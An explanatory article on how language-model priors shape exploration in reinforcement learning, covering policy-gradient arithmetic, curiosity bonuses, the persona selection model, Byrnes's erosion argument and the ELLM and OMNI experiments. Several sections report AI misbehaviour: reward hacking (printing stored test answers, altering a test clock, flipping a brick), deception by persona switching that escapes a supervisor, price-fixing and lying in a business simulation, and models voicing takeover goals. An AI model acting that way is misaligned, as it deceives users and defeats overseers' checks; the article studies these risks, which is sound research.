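# Language-model priors as guides to exploration in reinforcement learning, and whether they keep it near human-plausible behavior

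## How reinforcement learners explore, and what pretraining adds

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that grades the result, and changes so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Because nobody shows it the right action, it can learn only from what it tries. Exploration is the process that determines which actions it tries.

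For most of the field's history, reinforcement learners began exploring with random moves, sometimes with a bonus for reaching somewhere new. Researchers now often start from a language model, a network that has already learned from a large body of human writing which words tend to follow others. This makes some behaviors much easier to find and others harder, which matters to anyone who has to predict or supervise what the learner does.

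### One agent at a locked door

Suppose an agent in a simple text game is standing at a locked door. It can push the door, knock, use a key, or sing, and only singing opens the door. Its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, currently gives 70% to pushing, 25% to knocking, 4.9% to using the key and 0.1% to singing.

Policy-gradient methods, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as standard for language models, train such an agent in a loop. The policy samples an action, and the game returns a reward, say +1 if the door opens and −1 if it stays shut. The training program makes that action more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one, and then the updated policy samples again. Learning only from behavior that the current policy produced is called on-policy sampling.

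The arithmetic is short. The policy keeps a score for each action (a logit) and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total. REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient rule, adds η·R·(1 − p) to the score of the drawn action and subtracts η·R·p from the score of every other action. Here R is the reward, η is the step size, and p is the current probability of the action whose score is changing. Say the agent pushes, with η = 1:

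| Action | Before | After pushing earns −1 | After pushing earns +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 70.0% | 58.1% | 79.6% |
| Knock | 25.0% | 36.0% | 16.4% |
| Use the key | 4.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Sing | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.08% |

Neither update helps singing much, though it is the only action that works. When pushing fails, its probability falls by about 12 percentage points, and knocking gains roughly 93% of that, because the update raises the score of each action the agent did not draw in proportion to the probability that action already had. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derived this pattern for language models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few options hold nearly all the probability, most of what a penalized option loses goes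 to the others among those few. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that, in a single update, a stronger penalty leaves the probability among the remaining options at least as concentrated on the favorites as a weaker penalty does.

The fact that singing opens the door affects this arithmetic only when the policy samples singing, which at a probability of 0.1% happens about once in a thousand visits. Until then, nothing reinforces singing directly, though its probability can drift up or down as a by-product of updates to pushing and knocking. Updates from other doors can also shift it, since a neural network shares its weights across situations. If the game gives a reward of 0 instead of −1 for a shut door, as many tasks with rare rewards do, a failed push changes nothing.

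### Long tasks defeat random trying

A one-in-a-thousand chance of success is manageable, but random exploration becomes impractical when success takes many correct choices in a row. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a boat that starts in the top-left corner of an N-by-N grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. It reaches a chest in the bottom-right corner only if it goes right every time. A policy that chooses by coin flip succeeds with probability (1/2)^N. For N = 50, that is one episode in about 1.1 quadrillion (the paper mistakenly says "over a quintillion").

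Each move to the right also carries a tiny penalty, so before the boat first reaches the chest, the agent has only seen moving right reduce its reward. With epsilon-greedy exploration, a common method in which the agent acts at random a small share of the time, the expected learning time still grows as 2^N. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds otherwise solves the same grid within N episodes.

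The same problem occurs in larger environments. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a nine-room 3D maze with a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With that reward alone, the agent didn't find the goal in any trial, so training had no useful gradient.

### Bonuses for novelty, and the television problem

The traditional remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the designer adds to the task reward to encourage exploration. In the simplest version, the bonus for a state that the agent has visited n times is 1/√n, so new states give the largest bonus. Counting works poorly when the agent sees images, because almost no image recurs exactly, so designers use prediction error instead. A second network learns to predict what will happen next, and the agent gets a larger bonus where the prediction is worse. Researchers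 call this method "curiosity", and with it the agent in the nine-room maze typically learned to reach the goal every time.

In a variant, the second network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network. The copy is poor on screens unlike those the agent has visited, so a large error indicates a new screen. With this error as a bonus, the agent in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), epsilon-greedy exploration performed poorly on the same game, while agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points.

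Bonuses work, at least in games, but novelty is a poor stand-in for usefulness. The standard illustration is a television showing static. Because static is unpredictable, an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes this failure to confusing uncertainty that more data would reduce with uncertainty that is inherent in the environment. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the original proposal for curiosity bonuses and a first remedy for this problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's papers of 1991. The remedy was to reward reductions in prediction error instead of the size of the error.

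The maze study tested the thought experiment directly by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal reliably. Flipping channels for the bonus is a small case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

Copying a fixed network removes one source of this trouble, because that network's output is never random, but it does not remove all of it. In an experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with that bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. The television reduced their success rates by more similar amounts, about 11% for the first agent and 8% for the second.

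*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a house that works through every possible arrangement of the furniture. This case is harder than static, which is at least recognizable as noise, because each arrangement really is new, though almost none is worth reaching. People do not explore like this. They come to a video game already expecting keys to open doors and snakes to be enemies, and Du and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human players explored far worse once the objects no longer looked familiar.

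This may also explain why curiosity alone did so well on Atari. Burda and colleagues ran agents on 48 of the games without any game reward, and the better of two versions outscored a random player in 75% of them. They suggest that game designers lay out levels so that new things and rewarding things tend to coincide. If so, much of what guided the agents toward reward came from the games' design, and an agent in an environment not designed this way would need guidance from somewhere else.

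### What a base model learns from text

Human text is one such source. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it is adjusted with the single objective of raising the probability of the token that actually came next. It predicts better if it learns, besides grammar, that people put keys in locks and drink water, and that an open bracket in a program needs a closing one. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives the example of a model that already encodes whether a proof or program is at least well formed, even if that proof or program is useless.

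Pretraining fits these probabilities to what people write, not to what earns reward in a particular task, but they can still serve as a starting guess about what to try. This guess, called the language-model prior, consists of the probabilities that a pretrained model gives to goals, judgements or actions before it learns from the task.

Some theoretical work addresses why the guess tends to be useful. Later training depends on the base model putting enough probability on good responses, a property known as coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that next-token prediction implicitly favors coverage, and that average prediction loss, the usual measure of pretraining success, can be a poor predictor of how well the model will do after further training.

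The language model can also be the agent. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the state as the text so far, an action as the next token, and the model's output as already a policy. The agent has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step, so choosing uniformly at random would almost never produce a correct proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the agent on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program grades the whole answer, and in the basic method, described in *ARCA* (2026), every token in the answer gets the same grade.

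The locked-door arithmetic then applies token by token, and one experiment shows how much the prior contributes. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on competition mathematics by penalizing its wrong answers and never rewarding its right ones. Its single-attempt accuracy on the MATH test problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% of a standard method that used both kinds of answer. Penalties contain no information about what the right answer is. Zhu and colleagues explain the gain by suggesting that the probability taken from wrong answers moved to alternatives that were already likely under the model, and enough of those were correct. With a worse prior, the same penalties would have moved the probability to less helpful alternatives.

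### Twenty actions, ten steps

Suppose the text game were longer, with 20 actions available at every step and a reward only for one particular sequence of 10 actions. Uniform sampling would succeed with probability 20⁻¹⁰, or about one game in ten trillion. If a prior gave each correct step a probability of 0.5, the chance would rise to 0.5¹⁰, or one game in 1,024. At one game per second, the expected wait would drop from about 325,000 years to 17 minutes.

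Foster and colleagues measure this wait more generally. For each response, they divide its probability under the best policy by its probability under the base model, then take the largest ratio. Informally, this is the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance. In the example, if the best policy always plays the winning sequence, the ratio is exactly 1,024.

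That can still be too many. Zhu and colleagues sampled 8 answers per problem at each training step, and in this game fewer than 1% of such groups would contain a success. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, compares each attempt's reward with the group average, so when all eight attempts fail equally, the reward produces no update.

A prior that makes some action sequences more likely must also make others less likely, because the probabilities at each step sum to one. Suppose that at every step the prior gives half the probability to one of 20 actions and splits the other half evenly among the remaining 19. If the winning sequence consists of ten unfavored actions, the agent finds it about 600 times less often than it would by choosing actions uniformly at random.

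### Where the prior enters training

A language model can supply such priors from outside the agent by suggesting goals or actions. Du and colleagues prompt a language model for goals that fit the agent's current situation and reward the agent for reaching them. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024), the model proposes a short list of actions and the agent explores only within that list. A language model can also score events, so that the agent earns reward for those the model scores as progress. In RLVR, the language model is itself the policy.

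The base model can also anchor the policy. The training program then subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the current policy's probability distribution has moved from the base model's. A language model can also write the tasks, in which case the prior shapes both the tasks and the attempts at them.

The optimistic claim is that a learner whose trials start from human text will find successful strategies that are human-plausible, meaning likely under a model of human text, whether or not people would approve of them. People should then be able to recognize and anticipate its behavior after training.

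## The argument that a human-like prior keeps exploration humanlike

Spelled out, the optimistic claim is an argument in five steps:

1. A pretrained language model behaves much as people do, because it learned to predict what people write.
2. Reinforcement learning can reward only behavior that the policy samples.
3. Training updates mostly make the model's existing patterns of behavior more or less frequent. They seldom build new ones.
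4. The strategies that training finds therefore stay humanlike.
5. Humanlike strategies are less likely to end in catastrophe than strategies no person would think of.

No single author defends all five steps. This version joins points from several writers, some of whom reject the conclusion.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come closest to making this argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training mostly refines one of them. They expect dangerous behavior in such a model to look familiar to people, which is a weaker claim than expecting it to be rare. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, agrees that today's models get nearly all their abilities by imitating human text, but argues that more reinforcement learning will wear away the good behavior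 that came with this imitation.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents built around language models are safer because people can read their goals and plans. They mean agents whose model weights stay fixed during operation, and they recommend such agents as an alternative to reinforcement learners. Their paper is therefore relevant to whether humanlike strategies are safer, but it has little bearing on whether reinforcement learning keeps strategies humanlike.

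The point about sampling applies to any prior, whether or not it is human-like. It also restricts training less than it seems to, because updates can change the probability of actions the agent has never tried, such as singing at the locked door.

### Three meanings of "humanlike"

Suppose a model has to make a slow program pass a speed test. It could tidy up the main loop, as most programmers would. It could store the expected answers and print them instead of computing them, a trick that programmers know well and that whoever set the test would reject. It could alter the clock that the test reads, which a person might think of but few would write down. Or it could find an arrangement of instructions too tangled for any programmer to have come up with, but which does run faster and might delight the program's owner.

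"Humanlike" can therefore mean that a strategy is human-plausible (probable under a model of human text), that it is conceivable (a person might think of it), or that people would approve of it. Tidying the loop qualifies on every count. Printing stored answers is human-plausible without being acceptable, while the tangled program may be acceptable without being conceivable. The five steps do not all depend on the same meaning:

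| Step | What "humanlike" has to mean |
|---|---|
| The pretrained model behaves as people do | Human-plausible |
| Training rewards only what the policy samples | Nothing; this holds for any prior |
| Updates reuse existing patterns | Human-plausible, for each pattern taken singly |
| The strategies found stay humanlike | Human-plausible if people are to anticipate them, conceivable if people only need to recognize them |
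| Humanlike strategies are less often catastrophic | Approved of, or at least familiar enough for a supervisor to catch in time |

Pretraining makes exploration resemble what a human might plausibly do, but the conclusion that it is safe depends on humans approving of the behavior or supervising it alertly. None of the argument's intermediate steps links plausibility to either condition, and plausible behavior can be harmful, since human text describes plenty of harmful conduct.

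### How models and people explore

Researchers can measure how closely language models' exploration resembles people's. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had four language models play the video game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements to make new ones. For example, water and fire make steam. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs, about 1 in 75, produce anything.

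Each model received the rules, its current inventory and a record of its earlier attempts, and played for 500 turns. Pan and colleagues compared the results with the records of 29,493 human players.

| Player | Average number of elements discovered within 500 turns |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

The human average probably understates how well people explore, because 90% of them stopped before 500 turns.

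Pan and colleagues then estimated what guided the choices. One candidate was uncertainty, a preference for elements the player had seldom used. The researchers scored an element used t times after T turns as √(log T / (t + 1)), which falls with use much as the count-based bonuses in older reinforcement learning do. The other was empowerment, a preference for elements that allow many further combinations. In this game "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one, so a player who understands the words can guess which is more useful.

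Every model except o1 gave empowerment almost no weight, far less than people did, even though word meanings are what a prior learned from text should supply. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, led the models to repeat themselves less and rely more on uncertainty, but most of their new combinations produced nothing, and their use of empowerment didn't clearly change.

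Pan and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 70B settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment, which is the explanation the paper's title refers to. The internal feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2, and the features that best predicted the model's choices were also in the early layers, but the feature that best tracked empowerment was in layer 72. Switching off the empowerment feature reduced the model's already small use of empowerment as a strategy. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most moves invalid, so this result shows little about exploration.

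OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It gave empowerment even more weight than people did and found about four times as many elements. Of the four models, o1 therefore seemed to choose for the most humanlike reasons, even though its results were far above the human average. It differs from the other models in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to reinforcement learning alone.

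Other evidence of this kind is more limited. Pan and colleagues mention preliminary findings that language models explore less than people, and note that much earlier research used bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *LLMsPark* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play strategy games, reports that many rely too heavily on known strategies and that some adapt poorly to unfamiliar situations.

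The four models in the alchemy study date from 2024. All had already been through post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and their weights stayed fixed while they played. The argument is about base models and what reinforcement learning does to them, so the study tests the resemblance between models and people only indirectly. Still, it suggests that a model can learn what people write without learning to search as they do. A model that explores less than people may be easy to predict, but that would be because it tries a narrow range of things, and training that rewards discovery tends to widen that range.

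### Reusing characters learned from text

The argument that updates reuse existing patterns starts with what a network must learn in order to predict text well. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. Marks and colleagues call a character that a model can simulate this way a persona. Models learn many personas in pretraining, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems.

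Post-training then focuses on one persona, the Assistant, which is the character the model writes as when it answers a user. Under the persona selection model, training changes how the language model represents that character's personality, preferences, beliefs and goals. To predict how the system will behave in a new situation, one asks what such a character would do.

Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning could in principle build something quite different from the human-like prior, since networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human examples. They give two reasons to expect otherwise in language models. One is that post-training may mostly elicit abilities the base model already has. For example, a base model that can write excellent code will often write mediocre code, because mediocre code is common in its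 training text, and post-training makes excellent code its usual output. They say it is very poorly understood how much of post-training works this way, and they cite evidence on both sides.

The other reason is that training tends to reuse what a model already has. Personas already pursue goals in many circumstances, so adjusting one is a simpler way to fit the training data than building new mechanisms for pursuing goals. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which adapted one ancestral forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. Most post-training also rewards behavior that fits a persona, since developers want answers that a helpful and knowledgeable person might give.

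In the strictest version of this view, training on an example means conditioning on it as evidence. The model starts with a range of hypotheses about who is writing, and each example strengthens the hypotheses that predicted it. Suppose the model starts with a 99% chance that the writer is a careful programmer, who leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and a 1% chance that the writer is a malicious programmer, who plants one in 50% of programs. By Bayes' rule, seeing one program with a hole raises the chance that the writer is malicious from 1% to 34%, and seeing a second raises it to 96%.

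Something similar happens in real training, though it is messier. Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain experiments in which models trained to write insecure code later said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. The same training no longer had this effect when researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, which made writing it evidence of obedience rather than malice.

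Rewarding one action can make the model more likely to explore other actions that the same sort of character would take. Its behavior could become much less acceptable while remaining entirely plausible for a human.

Measurements inside the network also suggest reuse. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into recognizable features, and an autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works after post-training. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. They caution that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse.

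However, post-trained models are not pure predictors of text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the model's next task is a dice problem (heads) or a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model was continuing the user's words rather than speaking as the Assistant, and a fair coin is equally likely to land on either side. Yet it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome about a 50% probability.

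Some model behavior, such as solving advanced mathematics but stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, fits no human character well. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is portraying a humanlike character but lacks the ability to do it accurately, just as a character in a novel may say something false because the author didn't know better. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender could explain almost any strange behavior this way.

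They also expect that the point about elicitation may weaken, because much larger post-training runs would give a network more opportunity to learn new behavior from scratch. They are less sure about the bias toward reuse, which might fail on tasks unlike anything a human character does, such as interpreting raw genomic data or directly operating hundreds of scattered factories. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression from experience is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to behavior, though they offer no measurement.

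### From familiar patterns to unfamiliar strategies

Even if training only reuses existing patterns, it may settle on strategies that people would not have expected. A strategy with a probability of 0.1% is atypical, but a training run that samples a million attempts will try it about a thousand times. If it gets more reward than the usual strategy, training can make it the most common one. Knowing what people usually write does little to predict which rare strategy will get the most reward.

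Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recall a match against one of the world's best Go players in which AlphaGo's 37th move was so far from human practice that commentators took it for a mistake. The move proved pivotal. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and only then improved by playing against itself, so its reinforcement learning began from a human prior. It also searched ahead through possible continuations, so the learned policy wasn't solely responsible for the move. Even so, the case shows that a learner that starts from human examples can come to act in ways that experts don't recognize.

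A strategy can also be strange as a whole even if each part looks ordinary. Marks and colleagues consider a model trained to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch to whichever persona holds a given user's attention. Each reply would read as if a person had written it, and no persona would aim to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would.

They also give an example of deception. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training rewards well-informed answers, except that the model must deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened and Alice is never asked, so the system misleads the user even though neither character lies. A supervisor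 looking for a dishonest character would therefore miss the deception.

Byrnes worries instead about how much reinforcement learning a model receives. He thinks that when a current language model does something competent, it is nearly always because people would write something similar in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with admittedly rough guesses of the probability that a network would produce a difficult mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RLVR.

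If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits in this example, or 95%. Byrnes puts the share for language models in general at 99%. Both percentages reflect how improbable the behavior was before pretraining, and a few bits can still decide what a model does. A strategy that pretraining leaves at one in a thousand needs only about ten more bits to become nearly certain. Almost everything in a model can therefore come from human text while reinforcement learning determines which parts of it people see.

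Byrnes sorts the behavior of a pretrained model into three groups: nice behavior that would stay nice, nice behavior that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and grumpy or incoherent behavior. People who behave nicely in text seldom turn out to have been plotting, so lasting niceness is much more common than treacherous niceness at first. Training on human feedback removes most of the third group but doesn't change the ratio between the first two, because they look the same. RLVR then selects for success at the task by whatever means work, and Byrnes expects treachery to gain at the expense of everything else.

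The proportions come from a diagram he calls oversimplified. He supports the last stage with a general argument about goal-seeking systems and with reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. He notes that some of this cheating came from faulty training environments that rewarded it, and he presumes developers will fix them. He does not know whether better environments could stop the erosion altogether.

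Byrnes and Marks et al. disagree less about current models than their tone suggests. Both think that post-training mostly chooses among patterns the model already had. They disagree about whether a decent character remains an easy way to earn the reward. Both accounts predict much the same behavior as long as an honest and diligent worker would solve the training tasks about as well as anything else. Their predictions differ on tasks where such a worker would fail but cheating would succeed.

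### Familiar strategies and safety

Even if strategies did stay humanlike, someone would still have to show that this makes catastrophe less likely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is about people being able to state an agent's goals and read its plans. The language agents they describe keep beliefs, goals and plans as written sentences and repeatedly call a language model to act on them. One such agent, a resident of a simulated town, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading the neighbors to vote for him, following a plan that anyone could have read.

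They contrast this with a reinforcement learner that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would receive the instruction in English and rely on common sense about what stacking means. RLVR removes some of this advantage because, although the instruction may be in English, the reward again goes to any output that passes a formal test.

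Marks and colleagues also defend familiarity mainly because it helps supervisors. If dangerous behavior comes from ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, auditors know what to look for and can train detectors on the many examples in human writing. This makes harm easier to find but not less common. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and had to maximize profits, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. People immediately recognize both strategies, and price-fixing is a persistent enough problem among humans that there are laws against it.

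Models may also stop resembling people at high levels of ability. Nobody has observed an agent far more capable than any human, so human text contains no record of how one behaves. It does contain stories about such agents, but these offer little reassurance. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock motive in tales of AI takeover. Byrnes adds that a language model could reach superintelligence only through far more selection for competence and far less influence from internet text. He mainly expects a different type of advanced AI, to which the five-step argument would not apply because it would learn by reinforcement and never imitate text.

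Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer a version of this objection with a thought experiment. A language agent is mining the seabed from a submersible, out of contact with anyone, when it meets an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They see no reason the agent couldn't think about the creatures under a description such as "new lifeform". They concede a real danger that it would keep mining, but they think a human crew might do the same, and they expect that the agent's reasons would still be readable. However, although the situation is unfamiliar, the thought experiment doesn't require the agent to be smarter than a person.

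Another reply is that people can write the missing examples. Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories of admirable AI systems to the training text, including systems with traits that few human characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working alongside many copies of themselves. They cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

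Optimists can also argue that the move from human text to superintelligence could happen gradually. If each generation of systems can oversee the training of a slightly more capable one, no generation has to behave well far outside what its overseers understand. This works only if every generation passes on good intentions. Safeguards that only stop a badly motivated system from doing harm would not improve its successor's motives, and they would then have to work on a more capable system.

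Writing better examples also provides only partial guidance for exploration. An author can describe a superintelligent character who is honest and does not mind being switched off, but cannot write down the strategies that character would discover, because working them out would take abilities the author lacks.

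## Language models that suggest goals and actions to a separate agent

A language-model prior is easiest to inspect when the language model and the learner are separate programs. The model suggests goals or actions in words, an ordinary reinforcement learner explores, and researchers can compare the suggestions with what earned reward. If human text keeps exploration humanlike, this should be visible in the comparison.

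### Paying an agent to follow suggestions

The approach goes back to ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), a 2023 system by Du and colleagues. They tested it mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional, Minecraft-like game with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. In the original game, a single "do" action has whatever effect suits the object in front of the player. Du and colleagues replaced it with verb-noun pairs, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a furnace.

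While exploring, the agent gets no reward from the game itself. Instead, ELLM repeats this procedure at every step:

1. A captioning program describes in words what the agent sees, faces and carries.
2. The language model (OpenAI's Codex) reads the caption and a list of permitted verbs, then suggests goals such as "drink water" or "attack cow".
3. The program drops any goal that the agent has already achieved in the current episode.
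4. The agent acts, and a second captioning program describes what it did.
5. An encoder turns this caption and each remaining goal into vectors, and the program measures how similar they are.
6. If the best match exceeds a threshold, the agent receives the similarity as its reward. Otherwise it receives nothing.

In symbols, let c be the caption of what the agent did, g₁ to gₖ the remaining goals, E the encoder and T the threshold. The reward r is then:

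s = max over i of [E(c) · E(gᵢ)] / [‖E(c)‖ ‖E(gᵢ)‖]

r = s if s > T, and r = 0 otherwise

Dividing by the lengths of the vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Suppose T is 0.9 and the model has suggested two goals, attacking a cow and drinking water. If the agent attacks the cow, the caption matches the first goal exactly and the reward is 1. If it attacks the grass and neither similarity exceeds 0.9, the reward is 0.

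The suggestions change which behavior is rewarded, but they don't give the agent any skill. The agent starts with random weights, and it still has to achieve a goal by chance before it can learn to do so again.

After this training, the ELLM agent unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. An oracle version, which used every sensible goal for the current situation and an exact reward, reached 9. Methods that sought only novelty stayed below 3. One of these resembled the oracle except that it also rewarded nonsense such as drinking a tree. Common sense about goals therefore added more than 6 achievements per episode in this game, and the language model supplied at least half of that gain.

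The third step, which stops the agent from collecting the same reward twice, was essential. Without it, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals.

Du and colleagues also used the trained agents to help new agents learn seven specific tasks, such as chopping down four trees in a row. Continuing to train the old agent worked badly, because it often forgot even how to move around and use objects. Training a new agent and letting the old one choose half of its exploratory moves worked better. ELLM was the only method with at least some success on all seven tasks.

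### Rewards for nonsense

Du and colleagues sorted the goals that the model suggested, and separately the goals for which the agent earned reward:

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | Chop a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | Attack a plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
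| Impossible in Crafter | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Goals that violate common sense made up about a sixth of the suggestions but a third of the rewards. Their share rose partly because the agent can't achieve impossible goals and can rarely achieve those that don't fit the situation, which leaves more of the rewards for other kinds of goals. But this alone would have raised their share to only about 20% (16.4 out of 81.3).

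A detail in an appendix to the paper may explain the rest. The program counts a goal as achieved if the agent attempts the action in front of the right object, whether or not anything happens. An agent that attacks a plant is therefore rewarded for attacking a plant, and one that tries to mine stone without a pickaxe can be rewarded for mining stone. Nonsensical goals are also likely to be easy to achieve. Mining grass takes only some nearby grass, whereas many sensible goals require finding a particular animal or gathering materials first. Du and colleagues don't test this last explanation, but nonsensical suggestions were nearly twice as likely as sensible ones to end in reward.

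The argument that human text keeps exploration humanlike concerns the language model's suggestions. ELLM used a crude check to decide which suggestions earned a reward, and this check doubled the share of nonsense. A more accurate language model would have helped, and so would checking whether the action had any effect.

A second experiment suggests that the achievement count is a poor guide to this problem. Du and colleagues replaced the original prompt, which had seven example goals, with one that had two examples and much longer instructions, including a warning not to suggest things like eating a skeleton. The share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, and 54.8% of the rewarded goals violated common sense, but the agent performed about as well as before. Each goal is rewarded only once per episode, so pursuing a nonsensical one probably takes little time, and an agent can earn most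 of its reward from such goals without this showing in its score.

The researchers wrote examples into the prompts, and these included six of the ten different sensible actions for which the original agent earned reward. Some of the common sense that guided the agent therefore came directly from the researchers rather than from the model's training text.

Both captioning programs in these experiments read the true state of the game. Du and colleagues also tried replacing the second with a network trained on 847 human captions and 900 synthetic ones, which introduced new errors. People had described chopping grass by its result, collecting a sapling, so the similarity check missed this achievement every time. The check also produced false positives, and chopping a tree often triggered the reward for chopping grass as well. ELLM's performance fell but remained relatively good.

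### The missing pickaxe

Missing suggestions caused a different problem. In Crafter, a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, and needs stone for the better tools that lead to iron and diamonds. The language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. The agent could still make one by accident, but it would get no reward for it.

Du and colleagues attribute errors like this mainly to missing knowledge of the particular game. The prompt may also have contributed, because it mentioned "a game" without naming Minecraft and listed the verbs the agent could use but not all the nouns. More training would not have fixed the omission, because the reward for that step stayed at zero however long the agent played.

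One proposed remedy is to add an ordinary novelty bonus, which also rewards the agent for discoveries the model did not suggest. This would probably help, but it would loosen the restriction that was supposed to keep exploration humanlike. Another proposed remedy is to tell the model what the agent has already achieved, so that the model can learn what is possible.

### Choosing which tasks to practice

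*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) centers on the second idea. Its agent practices named tasks, and a standard way to choose the next one is by learning progress, which is how quickly the agent's success rate on a task is changing. OMNI measures this as the gap between two running averages of the success rate, one of which responds faster. The gap is zero for tasks that the agent always fails or has fully mastered. A falling success rate counts as well as a rising one, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting.

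An agent can make progress forever on trivial variations of a task. After learning to collect three pieces of wood, it can learn to collect four, then five. So Zhang and colleagues give a language model a list of what the agent does well and ask which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. The program multiplies the sampling weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001. If one new skill and nine variations of an old one show equal learning progress, this raises the new skill's share of practice from 10% to 99%.

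OMNI was tested in Crafter, in a grid world called BabyAI, and in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned across ten runs. A task counted as learned when the agent's success rate reached 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the third.

| Environment | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
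| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The clearest result comes from Crafter, where the researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 numerical variations and 1,023 tasks that always counted as failures. OMNI's agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for an agent guided by learning progress alone. It also learned more of the numerical variations, though it had hardly practiced them.

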